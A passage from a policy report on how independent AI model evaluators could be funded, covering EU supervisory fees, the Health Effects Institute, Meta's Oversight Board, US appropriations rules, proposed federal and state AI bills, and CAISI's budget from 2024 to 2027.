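The ceiling can shift most of the cost onto one company. Suppose supervision costs €45 million, and three companies have 200 million, 200 million and 100 million users. Based on users alone, they would pay €18 million, €18 million and €9 million. But suppose the first company made a profit of €100 billion, the second made a loss and the third made a profit of €10 billion, so their ceilings are €50 million, zero and €5 million. The second company then pays nothing, the third pays €5 million and the first pays the remaining €40 million, although the first and second have the same number of users.

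Meta complained about this feature when it challenged its first bill, because loss-making companies with many users left others to pay for their supervision. TikTok complained that the Commission had miscounted users, for instance by counting people twice if they switched between a phone and a computer. A similar ceiling would suit AI particularly badly, because some frontier developers have made large losses while releasing models that need a lot of testing, and they could end up paying nothing. A levy based on revenue or spending on computing would avoid that problem but would be harder on small developers that had not yet made a profit.

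On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's 2023 fee decisions for Meta and TikTok on a narrow point. The individual decisions that imposed the fees also set out the Commission's method for counting users. The court held that this method was an essential part of the fee calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it through a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

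To avoid a funding gap, the court kept the annulled decisions in effect while the Commission corrected the procedure, for up to twelve months after the judgments became final. Meta and TikTok therefore did not get an immediate refund. The court did not find that the companies owed nothing, and the Commission said that the ruling required only a formal correction and that the principle of the fee stood.

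This history is more reassuring than the CFPB's because the levy continued despite the companies' legal challenge. The companies had money and good lawyers, but they had to identify a legal fault, and the court could order the Commission to fix it without cutting off its income. The case also shows why lawmakers should put the formula, including how to count whatever it measures, into a properly adopted rule before anyone sends a bill. If an AI levy were based on computing power, for example, developers would have a strong incentive to contest how the regulator measured it.

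Paying the fee gives the companies no say over who supervises them. But the Commission supervises the companies, estimates its own costs and bills them for those costs. The law limits the total to what supervision costs, and the courts can review the calculation, but a company may reasonably worry that the Commission has little reason to keep those costs down. An AI fund could have a separate body approve its budget, as the SEC approves the PCAOB's, though that body would then be a target for political pressure.

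### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, has funded research on air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's vehicle makers each provide about half of its core budget. The two sides often disagree about how strict pollution limits should be, so each benefits from research the other will find hard to dismiss.

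HEI's Research Committee selects and oversees its studies. A separate Review Committee, which plays no part in selecting them, examines the finished reports and publishes its own comments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that the committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. HEI also publishes negative results, so a sponsor can't count on an unwelcome study being withheld.

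Its best-known work is a reanalysis of the Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six US cities. After they adjusted for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

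Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard didn't want to publish it, because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, but agreed to let a team chosen by HEI analyse it. Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led the team, which reported in 2000. It checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and found a programming fault that had cut short some participants' records. With the fault corrected, the difference in death rates was 28%, slightly more than Harvard had reported.

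The team then tried other statistical methods and other possible explanations for the deaths. The link between fine particles and mortality largely held up, although it was stronger among less educated people, and the Cancer Society data also linked deaths to sulphur dioxide. Vehicle makers, who paid half of HEI's core budget, had reason to prefer a different answer, so this is good evidence that HEI could publish a finding that one of its funders disliked. It is weaker evidence of what HEI would do with a result that both funders wanted to avoid, because this finding suited the other funder.

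The reanalysis also offers a model for dealing with confidential evidence. A team that Harvard did not control examined the data, though Harvard's critics didn't see it. AI developers could likewise let a fund choose a team to examine internal records and report whether they support the developer's claims. This arrangement wouldn't satisfy everyone. In 2013, thirteen years after Krewski's team reported, the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from the same studies.

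HEI could lose funding from either side, since the vehicle makers can leave and the EPA's share depends on how much Congress gives the agency each year. For fiscal year 2026, President Trump proposed cutting the EPA's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut and in January 2026 approved about $8.8 billion, roughly 4% less than the year before. HEI's grant was still not guaranteed, because the EPA has some discretion over how it divides its research money. The EPA had already announced in July 2025 that it would close its own research office.

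If the EPA stopped paying, HEI would lose influence as well as half its core budget. The vehicle makers would become its main funders, and critics could dismiss its findings as industry research even if its committees worked as before. A jointly funded AI body would face the same danger. It could reduce the risk by holding a reserve large enough to cover the public share for a year or two, and by agreeing in advance that companies would not make up the shortfall.

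### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board and is its only funder. The board hears users' appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take that money back if it dislikes one of the board's rulings.

The trust also protects individual members. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, its legal entity holds their contracts, and no one can end a contract early without the trustees' consent. The trustees serve fixed terms. Meta alone therefore can't fire a member over one ruling. AI evaluators usually get less protection from their contracts with developers.

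But only Meta adds money to the trust. It has done so since the first payment, and the board would eventually close if Meta stopped. The protection is strongest just after a payment. It weakens as the balance falls, because members who want the board to continue then have more reason to avoid offending Meta. An AI developer that endowed an evaluator this way could reduce the problem by committing to the next payment several years before the money ran out.

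*Key Institutional Considerations* also describes the International Accord, in which clothing brands pay on a sliding scale for safety programmes in the factories that supply them. The Accord could survive losing one brand more easily than the Oversight Board could survive losing Meta, but it still needs enough brands to keep signing up.

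## Why public money depends on appropriations

A federal programme for AI evaluators would need Congress to keep voting it money, just as the International Accord needs clothing brands to keep signing up. The Appropriations Clause of the US Constitution forbids taking money out of the Treasury unless a law has appropriated it. Without an appropriation, an agency cannot pay an evaluator, even if the programme is well designed, the evaluator is willing and the president is supportive.

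The Antideficiency Act applies this rule to individual officials. They may not spend more than Congress has appropriated, or promise money that it has not yet appropriated. An official who breaks the law can lose their job, and one who does so knowingly risks a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. Prosecutions are practically unknown, but few grant officers would risk one. CAISI therefore could not firmly promise to pay an evaluator in 2029 from an appropriation that Congress hasn't passed.

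### Authorisation and appropriation

Congress usually decides on a programme twice. One committee writes the authorisation, and the appropriations committees then decide each year how much money the programme gets. Authorised sums are often much higher than the money that follows, because the appropriations committees have to fit every programme into a limited total and the authorising committee doesn't. Supporters can therefore announce a large authorisation without anyone having to cut something else to pay for it.

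Congress can also fund a body it hasn't authorised. CAISI has no formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, and has operated on money that Congress gives to NIST. The lack of an authorisation makes CAISI easier to change, and in 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could rename the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI without asking Congress. An authorisation would give CAISI a purpose and powers that a secretary couldn't alter alone, even if it brought no money.

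### A three-year grant, stage by stage

Suppose Congress authorises $20 million a year for grants to AI evaluators, and CAISI wants to give one nonprofit $6 million over three years to test models for dangerous biological capabilities. CAISI has to wait for the annual bill that funds the Commerce Department. That bill usually gives NIST a lump sum for research, and a separate committee report lists the programmes lawmakers expect the money to cover. If the lump sum doesn't grow, NIST can pay the evaluator only by taking money from other work.

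Even if the appropriation includes the full $20 million, the White House budget office must still release the money and can delay doing so. In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while the legal dispute continued. An evaluation programme with funding that expires after one year could lose it in the same way.

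Once CAISI has the money, it signs the award, which creates an "obligation", a legal commitment to pay. With a one-year appropriation, it must sign by 30 September, when the fiscal year ends. After that it can't make new commitments with the money, but it has five more years to pay for those it has already made.

CAISI could commit all $6 million of the grant at the start, even from a one-year appropriation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, treats a grant as meeting a need of the year in which the agency awards it. If CAISI instead contracted with the evaluator for a continuing service, such as monthly monitoring of models, a one-year appropriation could generally pay for no more than twelve months.

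Agencies often pay grants year by year anyway, because this lets them start more projects. With $20 million, CAISI could begin three fully funded grants, or ten that each receive $2 million for the first year. If Congress then appropriates nothing for the second year, the three fully funded evaluators would still have enough money to finish, while the ten would each have enough for only a third of their project.

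Suppose CAISI chooses to pay year by year. The second fiscal year begins on 1 October, and Congress often hasn't finished its appropriations by then. In that case it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that lets agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate. A three-month resolution would cover about $500,000 of the evaluator's $2 million. Continuing resolutions also normally forbid agencies from starting new programmes. CAISI could keep paying this evaluator, but another evaluator whose first grant was due that October would have to wait.

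If Congress passes neither a full appropriation nor a continuing resolution, the Antideficiency Act forces much of the government to shut down. Agencies may continue work that protects life or property, and work for which they still have money from earlier years. Research grants rarely qualify as protecting life or property. An evaluator with money from an existing award can often carry on, but the officials who approve its plans or release its payments may be furloughed. The autumn 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days. An evaluator that spends $2 million a year would need about $236,000 in reserve to cover a gap that long.

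The evaluator's payment in the third year is "subject to the availability of appropriations", a condition common in federal awards. This protects the government if Congress provides no money, but it doesn't always let an agency spend the money on something else and then claim that none is available. In *Cherokee Nation v. Leavitt* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the government had to honour its contracts with Native American tribes because Congress had appropriated a large enough lump sum, even though the agency had wanted to use the money elsewhere. In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), it applied the same reasoning even though the sum was too small to pay every tribe in full.

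Those tribes had contracts that promised payment. A grant recipient is usually in a weaker position, because the agency commits only to the current year and can then decide whether to continue. Federal grant rules also let an agency include a term allowing it to end an award that no longer serves its priorities. Since evaluators generally draw grant money as they spend it, even a fully funded grant can stop partway through. CAISI could reduce this risk by leaving that term out of its awards, or by limiting termination to fraud and poor performance.

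### Why fees do not automatically escape

CAISI can't avoid depending on appropriations just by charging developers. Under a rule that dates from 1849, an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury, where it becomes available for whatever Congress decides to fund. A 1952 law lets agencies charge for services that benefit particular people or companies, but it doesn't let them keep the proceeds.

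NIST is already allowed to keep the fees for some of its work. It sells calibrations and reference materials, which laboratories use to check their instruments, and uses the income to keep supplying them. It also runs a programme that accredits private testing laboratories and covers its costs from their fees. This programme is a fairly close precedent for licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), though accredited laboratories normally still get their income from the companies whose products they test.

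Congress can tie fees closely to appropriations, as it does with drug-review fees. The FDA may collect and spend these fees only to the extent that appropriations acts provide in advance. It also can't charge them in a year when its ordinary funding falls below the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, so Congress can't simply replace taxpayers' money with the industry's. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, next in September 2027.

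Because of the first condition, a shutdown affects even drug reviews that companies are willing to pay for. In autumn 2025 the FDA could keep reviewing existing applications with fees left over from earlier years, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee. A developer-funded evaluation programme with the same wording would have to turn away new models until Congress settled its budget dispute, even if that dispute had nothing to do with AI.

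Congress can also let an agency collect more in fees than it spends and use the difference elsewhere, as it did for years with the US Patent and Trademark Office. A 2011 law reserved the surplus for the office, but the office still needs an appropriation to spend it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has faced automatic federal spending cuts even though its fees never enter the ordinary budget.

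### The Great American AI Act and the bills that followed

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 102 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, but CAISI could keep whatever it received until it had spent it. The money would have to cover more than twenty duties, including evaluating models, developing methods to detect AI-generated content and licensing IVOs.

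The draft would also let CAISI charge IVOs and large frontier developers "reasonable fees" to recover its costs. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and CAISI could spend them "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation", a freedom the FDA lacks. CAISI could therefore continue its fee-funded work during a shutdown, as long as the account had money in it.

CAISI could charge fees only up to its costs, and it would first have to set them by rule after inviting public comment on a proposal, which takes time. The section, including the power to charge fees, would expire three years after the law passed. If Congress passed the law in January 2027 and CAISI took a year to write the rule, it would have only two years to collect fees. A three-year programme that began after the first fees arrived would lose that income before it ended.

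Neither the authorisation nor the fee provision sets money aside for independent evaluators. IVOs would pay CAISI for its oversight, and would probably pass much of that cost on to developers. CAISI could presumably buy some tests from outside evaluators as part of its own duties and use the fees to cover them. That would come close to a levy for independent evaluation, but CAISI would be free to spend all the money on its own staff.

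Those staff could earn more than most federal employees. The draft would let the commerce secretary pay technical experts up to the vice president's official salary, which is less than $300,000, and would remove NIST's cap of 15 such hires. Even the maximum would be well below METR's top advertised salary, so CAISI might still lose some candidates to the evaluators it was meant to supervise.

#### The money and the licensing go to different bills

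Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. This put the budget for a federal AI centre and the power to license IVOs in different bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

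Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish a centre at NIST to evaluate models that developers submit voluntarily. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, a fifth of the annual sum in the draft. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts at high rates of pay, but would get no new power to regulate. The section that creates it would expire five years after the bill became law, so if that happened in January 2027, the centre would lose its legal basis about three months into the last year of authorised funding.

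The safety rules for the largest models moved to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The bill does not authorise any sum. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or plan count as significant. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and decide disputes over what developers remove from published assessments.

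The bill would require the Under Secretary to charge large developers enough in fees to cover the cost of a registration scheme. A developer that didn't pay could face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The fees would cover only registration, and the bill doesn't let the Under Secretary keep them. Under the general rule they would go to the Treasury, so even the registration scheme would need an appropriation.

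| Federal text | Money authorised | Fees | Licenses IVOs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Cover CAISI's costs; CAISI may keep and spend them | Yes |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None in PRIA's summary | No |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Cover registration only; no permission to keep them | Yes |

The lack of an authorised sum doesn't by itself rule out funding. When Congress gives an agency new duties without new money, the agency can generally pay for them from an existing appropriation that covers that type of work. The Commerce Department could start a small office this way, but the office would compete for money with the department's other work. Congress could also appropriate money for the office later without having authorised a figure.

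#### Developers would still hire the evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own evaluator for both kinds of outside review. Each year, a large developer would have to hire a third party to audit whether it followed its own safety plan. "Large" means having revenue above $50 million and spending at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The developer could pay the auditor but couldn't make payment depend on the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

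A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the safety plan was good enough and report at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. Neither type of evaluator would receive public money.

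The bill would partly address the incentives this arrangement creates. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to check an earlier result. In the earlier inequality, these measures raise both the chance that someone exposes a lenient report and how much the evaluator loses if that happens. But a developer could still replace an IVO that reports candidly.

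But someone would have to pay for the checking. If the Under Secretary orders a developer to obtain an extra assessment, the developer would presumably pay. If the Under Secretary instead orders an IVO to produce one, the bill doesn't provide for anyone to pay the IVO. A regulator without a budget for repeat assessments would have good reason to order few, although the experiment in Gujarat suggests that such checks are important for keeping auditors honest.

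The bill would require applicants to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry before becoming IVOs, and would leave the details to the Under Secretary's rules. Those rules must make IVOs report where their money comes from. They could conceivably cap the share of an IVO's income from any one developer, but there are so few very large developers that a low cap might leave nobody able to qualify. The GAO would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence, and could recommend a different way to pay them.

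A shortage of money could prevent the IVO requirement from taking effect. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. Without money for enough staff to review applications, that year might never start. Meanwhile, the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing their own verification requirements on developers. The simpler annual audit wouldn't depend on licensing and would begin a year after the law passed.

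On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The revisions would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and expand independent verification, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The full text had not appeared by 29 November, so it was unclear whether the new office would have an authorised budget or be able to keep any fees.

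The bill has made little formal progress. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and the September copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. If the bill hasn't become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, which may improve the prospects for stricter verification. Democratic control doesn't guarantee funding, because the new majority will also have to choose between this and many other programmes.

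### State laws have the same gap

Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire independent auditors for annual audits starting in 2028. Because the developers pay, the audits don't depend on the state's budget, though the state still needs money to enforce the law. This is a strong practical attraction of the developer-pays model for lawmakers who can't find money for evaluators, since the requirement stays in force during a government shutdown or a bad budget year. But letting companies choose their auditors gives the auditors an incentive to please them.

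California lawmakers have considered schemes that would need more administration. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private verification bodies, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither proposal would have the state buy evaluations. A state can charge applicants for this administrative work, but California's constitution requires an appropriation before anyone can take money from the state treasury.

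A few words in a California fee clause can matter more than the size of the fee. If the law makes the money available "upon appropriation by the Legislature", the agency can't spend it until lawmakers include it in a budget. If the money is "continuously appropriated", the agency can spend it without a new vote each year. A bill with the first phrase could charge every auditor in the state and still leave the office that supervises them without staff.

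### Ways to soften the dependence

Congress could appropriate money that lasts several years, or until the agency spends it, as the Great American AI Act draft proposed. This would help a programme survive a short shutdown and would remove the rush to sign awards before 30 September. It would also make it harder for a president to withhold money until it expires. But $20 million that CAISI could use over three years would still be $20 million in total, not $20 million a year.

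Congress also cannot bind later Congresses. It normally funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit that passed federal money to radio and television stations, two years in advance, partly to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two fiscal years, and the following month the corporation announced that it would close. The corporation was designed to keep politicians from influencing the stations, much as a public fund for evaluators would keep them from influencing individual tests, but that design did not protect its total funding.

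When Congress takes back money, it usually takes what an agency has not yet committed. An agency can therefore protect evaluators better by funding each grant in full when it signs the award than by keeping a large balance for later years. It would start fewer projects and have less power over an evaluator that did poor work. To keep some of that power, it could release the money in stages as the evaluator completes agreed tasks, regardless of what the tests find.

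Retained fees offer more lasting protection, since the agency needs no annual vote to spend them. They suit predictable work such as licensing, where each applicant creates a cost that the agency can measure and charge for. They are less suited to research into new tests, which benefits everyone and may have no obvious customer. Relying on fees would also make the agency's income depend on a few developers, who would have good reason to lobby over the rate and challenge the rule in court. The drug-review law's minimum for ordinary funding is worth copying because it stops Congress from cutting its own funding on the grounds that the industry is paying.

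#### A foundation for NIST

A public programme can receive gifts without waiting for the annual budget. The Commerce Department already has legal authority to accept them, but donors may prefer a separate organisation that can raise money, hire staff and make grants more quickly. Congress has set up nonprofit foundations to support the National Institutes of Health, the FDA and other agencies. A bill, the EPIC Act, would create the Foundation for Standards and Metrology to support NIST. The foundation could pool gifts from philanthropists and companies to support evaluation.

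A foundation could be useful for an urgent project that CAISI hasn't budgeted for, as Founders Pledge's grants were for the European AI Office. But it would depend on donors, and developers might be the most willing ones. Five alcohol companies, for example, committed about $68 million through the NIH's foundation towards a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking has health benefits. The NIH stopped the trial in 2018 after an inquiry found that its staff had sought the industry's money against NIH policy and had given the companies reason to expect a favourable result.

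The money had passed through a separate nonprofit, but the companies had been in contact with the people planning the study. A NIST foundation could refuse gifts from developers under evaluation, or accept them only for a general fund and keep donors out of test design. The first rule is safer but would probably bring in less money. Neither rule would stop donors from giving only when they liked the foundation's general direction.

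#### A federally funded research centre

The government could also sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, a private organisation that does long-term research for an agency under a special agreement. The agreement can last up to five years and be renewed by the agency. NIST has sponsored one of these centres, run by the nonprofit MITRE, for cybersecurity since 2014. A centre for AI evaluation could give specialists steadier work than a series of small grants, pay more than the civil service and handle sensitive government information.

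The agreement lasts longer than its funding. The agency still pays the centre mostly from appropriations, so a budget cut can reduce the work at any time. Concentrating staff and equipment in one centre would also recreate the "single point of failure" that Thurnherr and colleagues warn about. Because such a centre is usually very close to its sponsor, it is better suited to expanding the government's own evaluation capacity than to supporting a varied field of independent evaluators. The sponsor could ask the centre to fund other groups, but they would then depend on both the centre's choices and the agency's budget.

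### The case for annual control

Democratic accountability is a good reason not to insulate an evaluation fund too well from annual appropriations. Taxpayers can't refuse to pay, so voters should be able to stop a programme that wastes their money. Annual appropriations also make it harder for presidents to build up agencies that serve their own purposes. This matters especially for a body with access to frontier AI models, since its work could help the government use the models as well as check them.

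AI also changes quickly, so a fund with guaranteed income might keep paying for tests that models had long since passed, or support evaluators mainly because it had always supported them. If developers gained control of its board, permanent funding would protect their control. Annual appropriations give legislators a regular chance to notice and fix such problems, even if they often don't take it.

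But legislators can also use this power to keep researchers away from an unwelcome subject. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control, and redirected $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on firearm research. The agency largely avoided such research for more than twenty years, although the law didn't forbid it. Congress did not provide dedicated money for it again until the 2020 budget. A similar condition could make a public evaluation fund avoid a subject such as political bias in AI models.

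The democratic case is strongest when Congress reviews a programme and deliberately ends it. It is much weaker when funding is interrupted by an unrelated budget dispute, or by officials who delay releasing money that Congress has approved. Congress could avoid many of these interruptions and still keep the power to end a programme if it voted on a new round of money every year, let each round last for several years, and required CAISI to fund every grant in full at the start. Evaluators with an award could then finish their work even if Congress did not fund another round.

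## The budget record of government AI evaluators

CAISI has never had enough money to run the hypothetical $20 million grant programme in the previous section. For fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, Congress allowed it up to $10 million for all its work, less than the $13.6 million in contributions that METR alone received in 2024. The White House requested a much larger budget for 2027, but Congress had not approved one by early December 2026.

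### CAISI's budget from 2024 to 2027

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, after sending Congress its 2024 budget request, so Congress added the institute's first funding itself. NIST's main budget tables give a single figure for all the agency's AI work, which the table below uses where there is no figure for CAISI alone.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | House | Senate | Enacted | Committed by NIST |
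|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, because the institute did not exist yet | Passed the final law | Passed the final law | Up to $10 million | No separate figure |
| 2025 | About $48 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute | Passed no separate Commerce bill | Passed no separate Commerce bill | 2024 levels, extended for the year; $51.0 million for all AI work | $38.2 million for all AI work |
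| 2026 | No CAISI figure in NIST's budget briefings | Passed the final law | Passed the final law | Up to $10 million for CAISI; at least $55 million for all AI work | $70.0 million planned for all AI work |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | Committee approved a bill with $1.3 billion for NIST | Committee released a draft; no bill passed | Nothing by early December | Year still in progress |

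For 2026, the statement that accompanied the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding that work through CAISI. The $10 million is part of the $55 million and is a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI $6 million, spent the other $49 million on its other AI work and still followed the statement.

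Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) keeps the words "up to". But a letter from members of Congress asking for more money, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), describes the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, which sounds more like a guarantee. CAISI seems to have received the full amount. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million and NIST's total AI budget at $56 million. The extra $1 million could come from rounding or from elsewhere in NIST's AI budget.

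NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI in 2025, about three quarters. It planned to commit $14.0 million more in 2026 than Congress gave it for that year, so it seems to have carried the unused money forward. NIST had 81 AI positions in 2025 but only the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. Vacancies may explain part of the underspending, though slow approvals or projects planned for the following year could also explain it.

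### The request for 2027

The administration's request would more than double CAISI's budget, but NIST has given two totals. Its budget submission adds $16 million to the existing $11 million, for a total of $27 million. A June 2026 briefing, Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), gives $28 million. The briefing appears to have counted the entire increase in NIST's AI budget as CAISI's. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), that increase would be $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million would expand CAISI and $0.947 million would cover adjustments such as inflation.

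About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, including their cyber, chemical and biological risks. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five. The $16 million would also pay for research and for tests CAISI might not publish, so dividing it by the four extra reports in 2027 would not give the cost of a report.

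The request includes 34 new positions. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 for most of the technical posts and $169,000 for the more senior ones. The senior salary is a third of the highest salary METR advertises, though METR presumably pays most of its staff less than its advertised maximum.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, less than the administration wants to spend. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called this "insufficient" in the House Science Committee and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. An authorisation of $20 million would not necessarily prevent Congress from appropriating $27 million, but it would give opponents an argument for a smaller sum. The bill would also rename CAISI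 the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its third name in about three years.

#### Where the appropriation stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, promises investment in AI but doesn't mention CAISI.

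The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The draft's introductory statement supports AI research at NIST, but a draft provides no money. In mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when the committee would meet to debate it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

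By 24 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution was funding the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, described a December shutdown as a growing possibility because the parties disagreed over defence spending and a war in Iran, two disputes unrelated to AI evaluation.

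The White House budget office sent Congress a list of programmes that would need exceptions if lawmakers extended the continuing resolution to 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Akin's account of the list mentions NASA's Moon programme and submarines, but not CAISI.

If Congress grants that extension without an exception for CAISI, the centre would have about $5.5 million for the first half of the year, compared with $13.5 million under the request. Congress could still approve the full increase in April, but CAISI would then have only six months to hire people and spend the money before the next fiscal year. NIST had already assumed that the new positions would take time to fill, and budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year rather than 34.

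The Democrats' leading appropriators want to use their coming majorities in both chambers to change the final bills. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House committee, wants any agreement to block a proposed White House rule that she thinks would give political appointees much more control over federal spending. The rule could affect evaluators even if CAISI's budget doesn't change, because these appointees might influence who receives grants.

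### Congress and the proposed cuts to NIST

Annual appropriations can also protect an agency from cuts proposed by the president. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed to cut NIST's total budget by 28%, from $1,157.0 million to $831.9 million. It complained that NIST had funded school curricula with a "radical climate agenda", MeriTalk reports. The House panel responsible for the budget proposed $1.28 billion instead, and the Senate committee proposed $1.6 billion, according to *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025). Congress enacted $1,847.1 million, more than twice the administration's request.

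That total makes NIST's year look better than it was. The table below, in millions of dollars, combines figures from the June briefing and Gates and Szakal's March briefing, *NIST Budget Update* (2026). It separates NIST's regular work from earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects.

| | 2024 enacted | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
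|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research, including AI | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 303.0 | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks made up more than a third of NIST's budget in 2026. Without them, the budget grew by only 2.3% over 2025, and all of that growth went to buildings. Funding for laboratory research, which includes CAISI, fell by $13.3 million. Congress made this cut much smaller than the $150 million the administration had wanted.

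For 2027 the House committee again proposed far more for NIST than the administration requested, but the entire difference would go to earmarks and a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. Laboratory research would get $3.8 million less than the administration asked for and 14% less than in 2026. If the House figure became law, NIST could expand CAISI only by making deeper cuts to other research.

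The administration had planned such cuts anyway. AI was the only research area for which it requested an increase. It proposed taking $52.9 million from basic measurement science, $29.5 million from quantum research and $20.4 million from biotechnology. CAISI might still suffer indirectly if it lost access to colleagues who understand biology or computer security. But in this case the executive branch was trying to expand the government evaluator while a House committee was tightening the budget that pays for it, so an evaluator can't assume that any one branch will always protect it.

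Local interests may explain what the House committee chose to save. The manufacturing programme supports centres across the country, and earmarks fund projects that individual members chose. CAISI has no similar network of recipients. A grant programme with evaluators in many states might have more defenders in Congress than a single office in NIST, but spreading the money to win votes could leave each evaluator with too little to do good work.

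### Interruptions and changes in staff

The 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025 caused only part of that year's delay. Congress did not enact NIST's full-year budget until late January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. A timeline in NIST's March briefing shows the executive branch then reviewing the agency's spending plan. An outside evaluator seeking a new CAISI award could have waited half the fiscal year before officials were ready to sign one.

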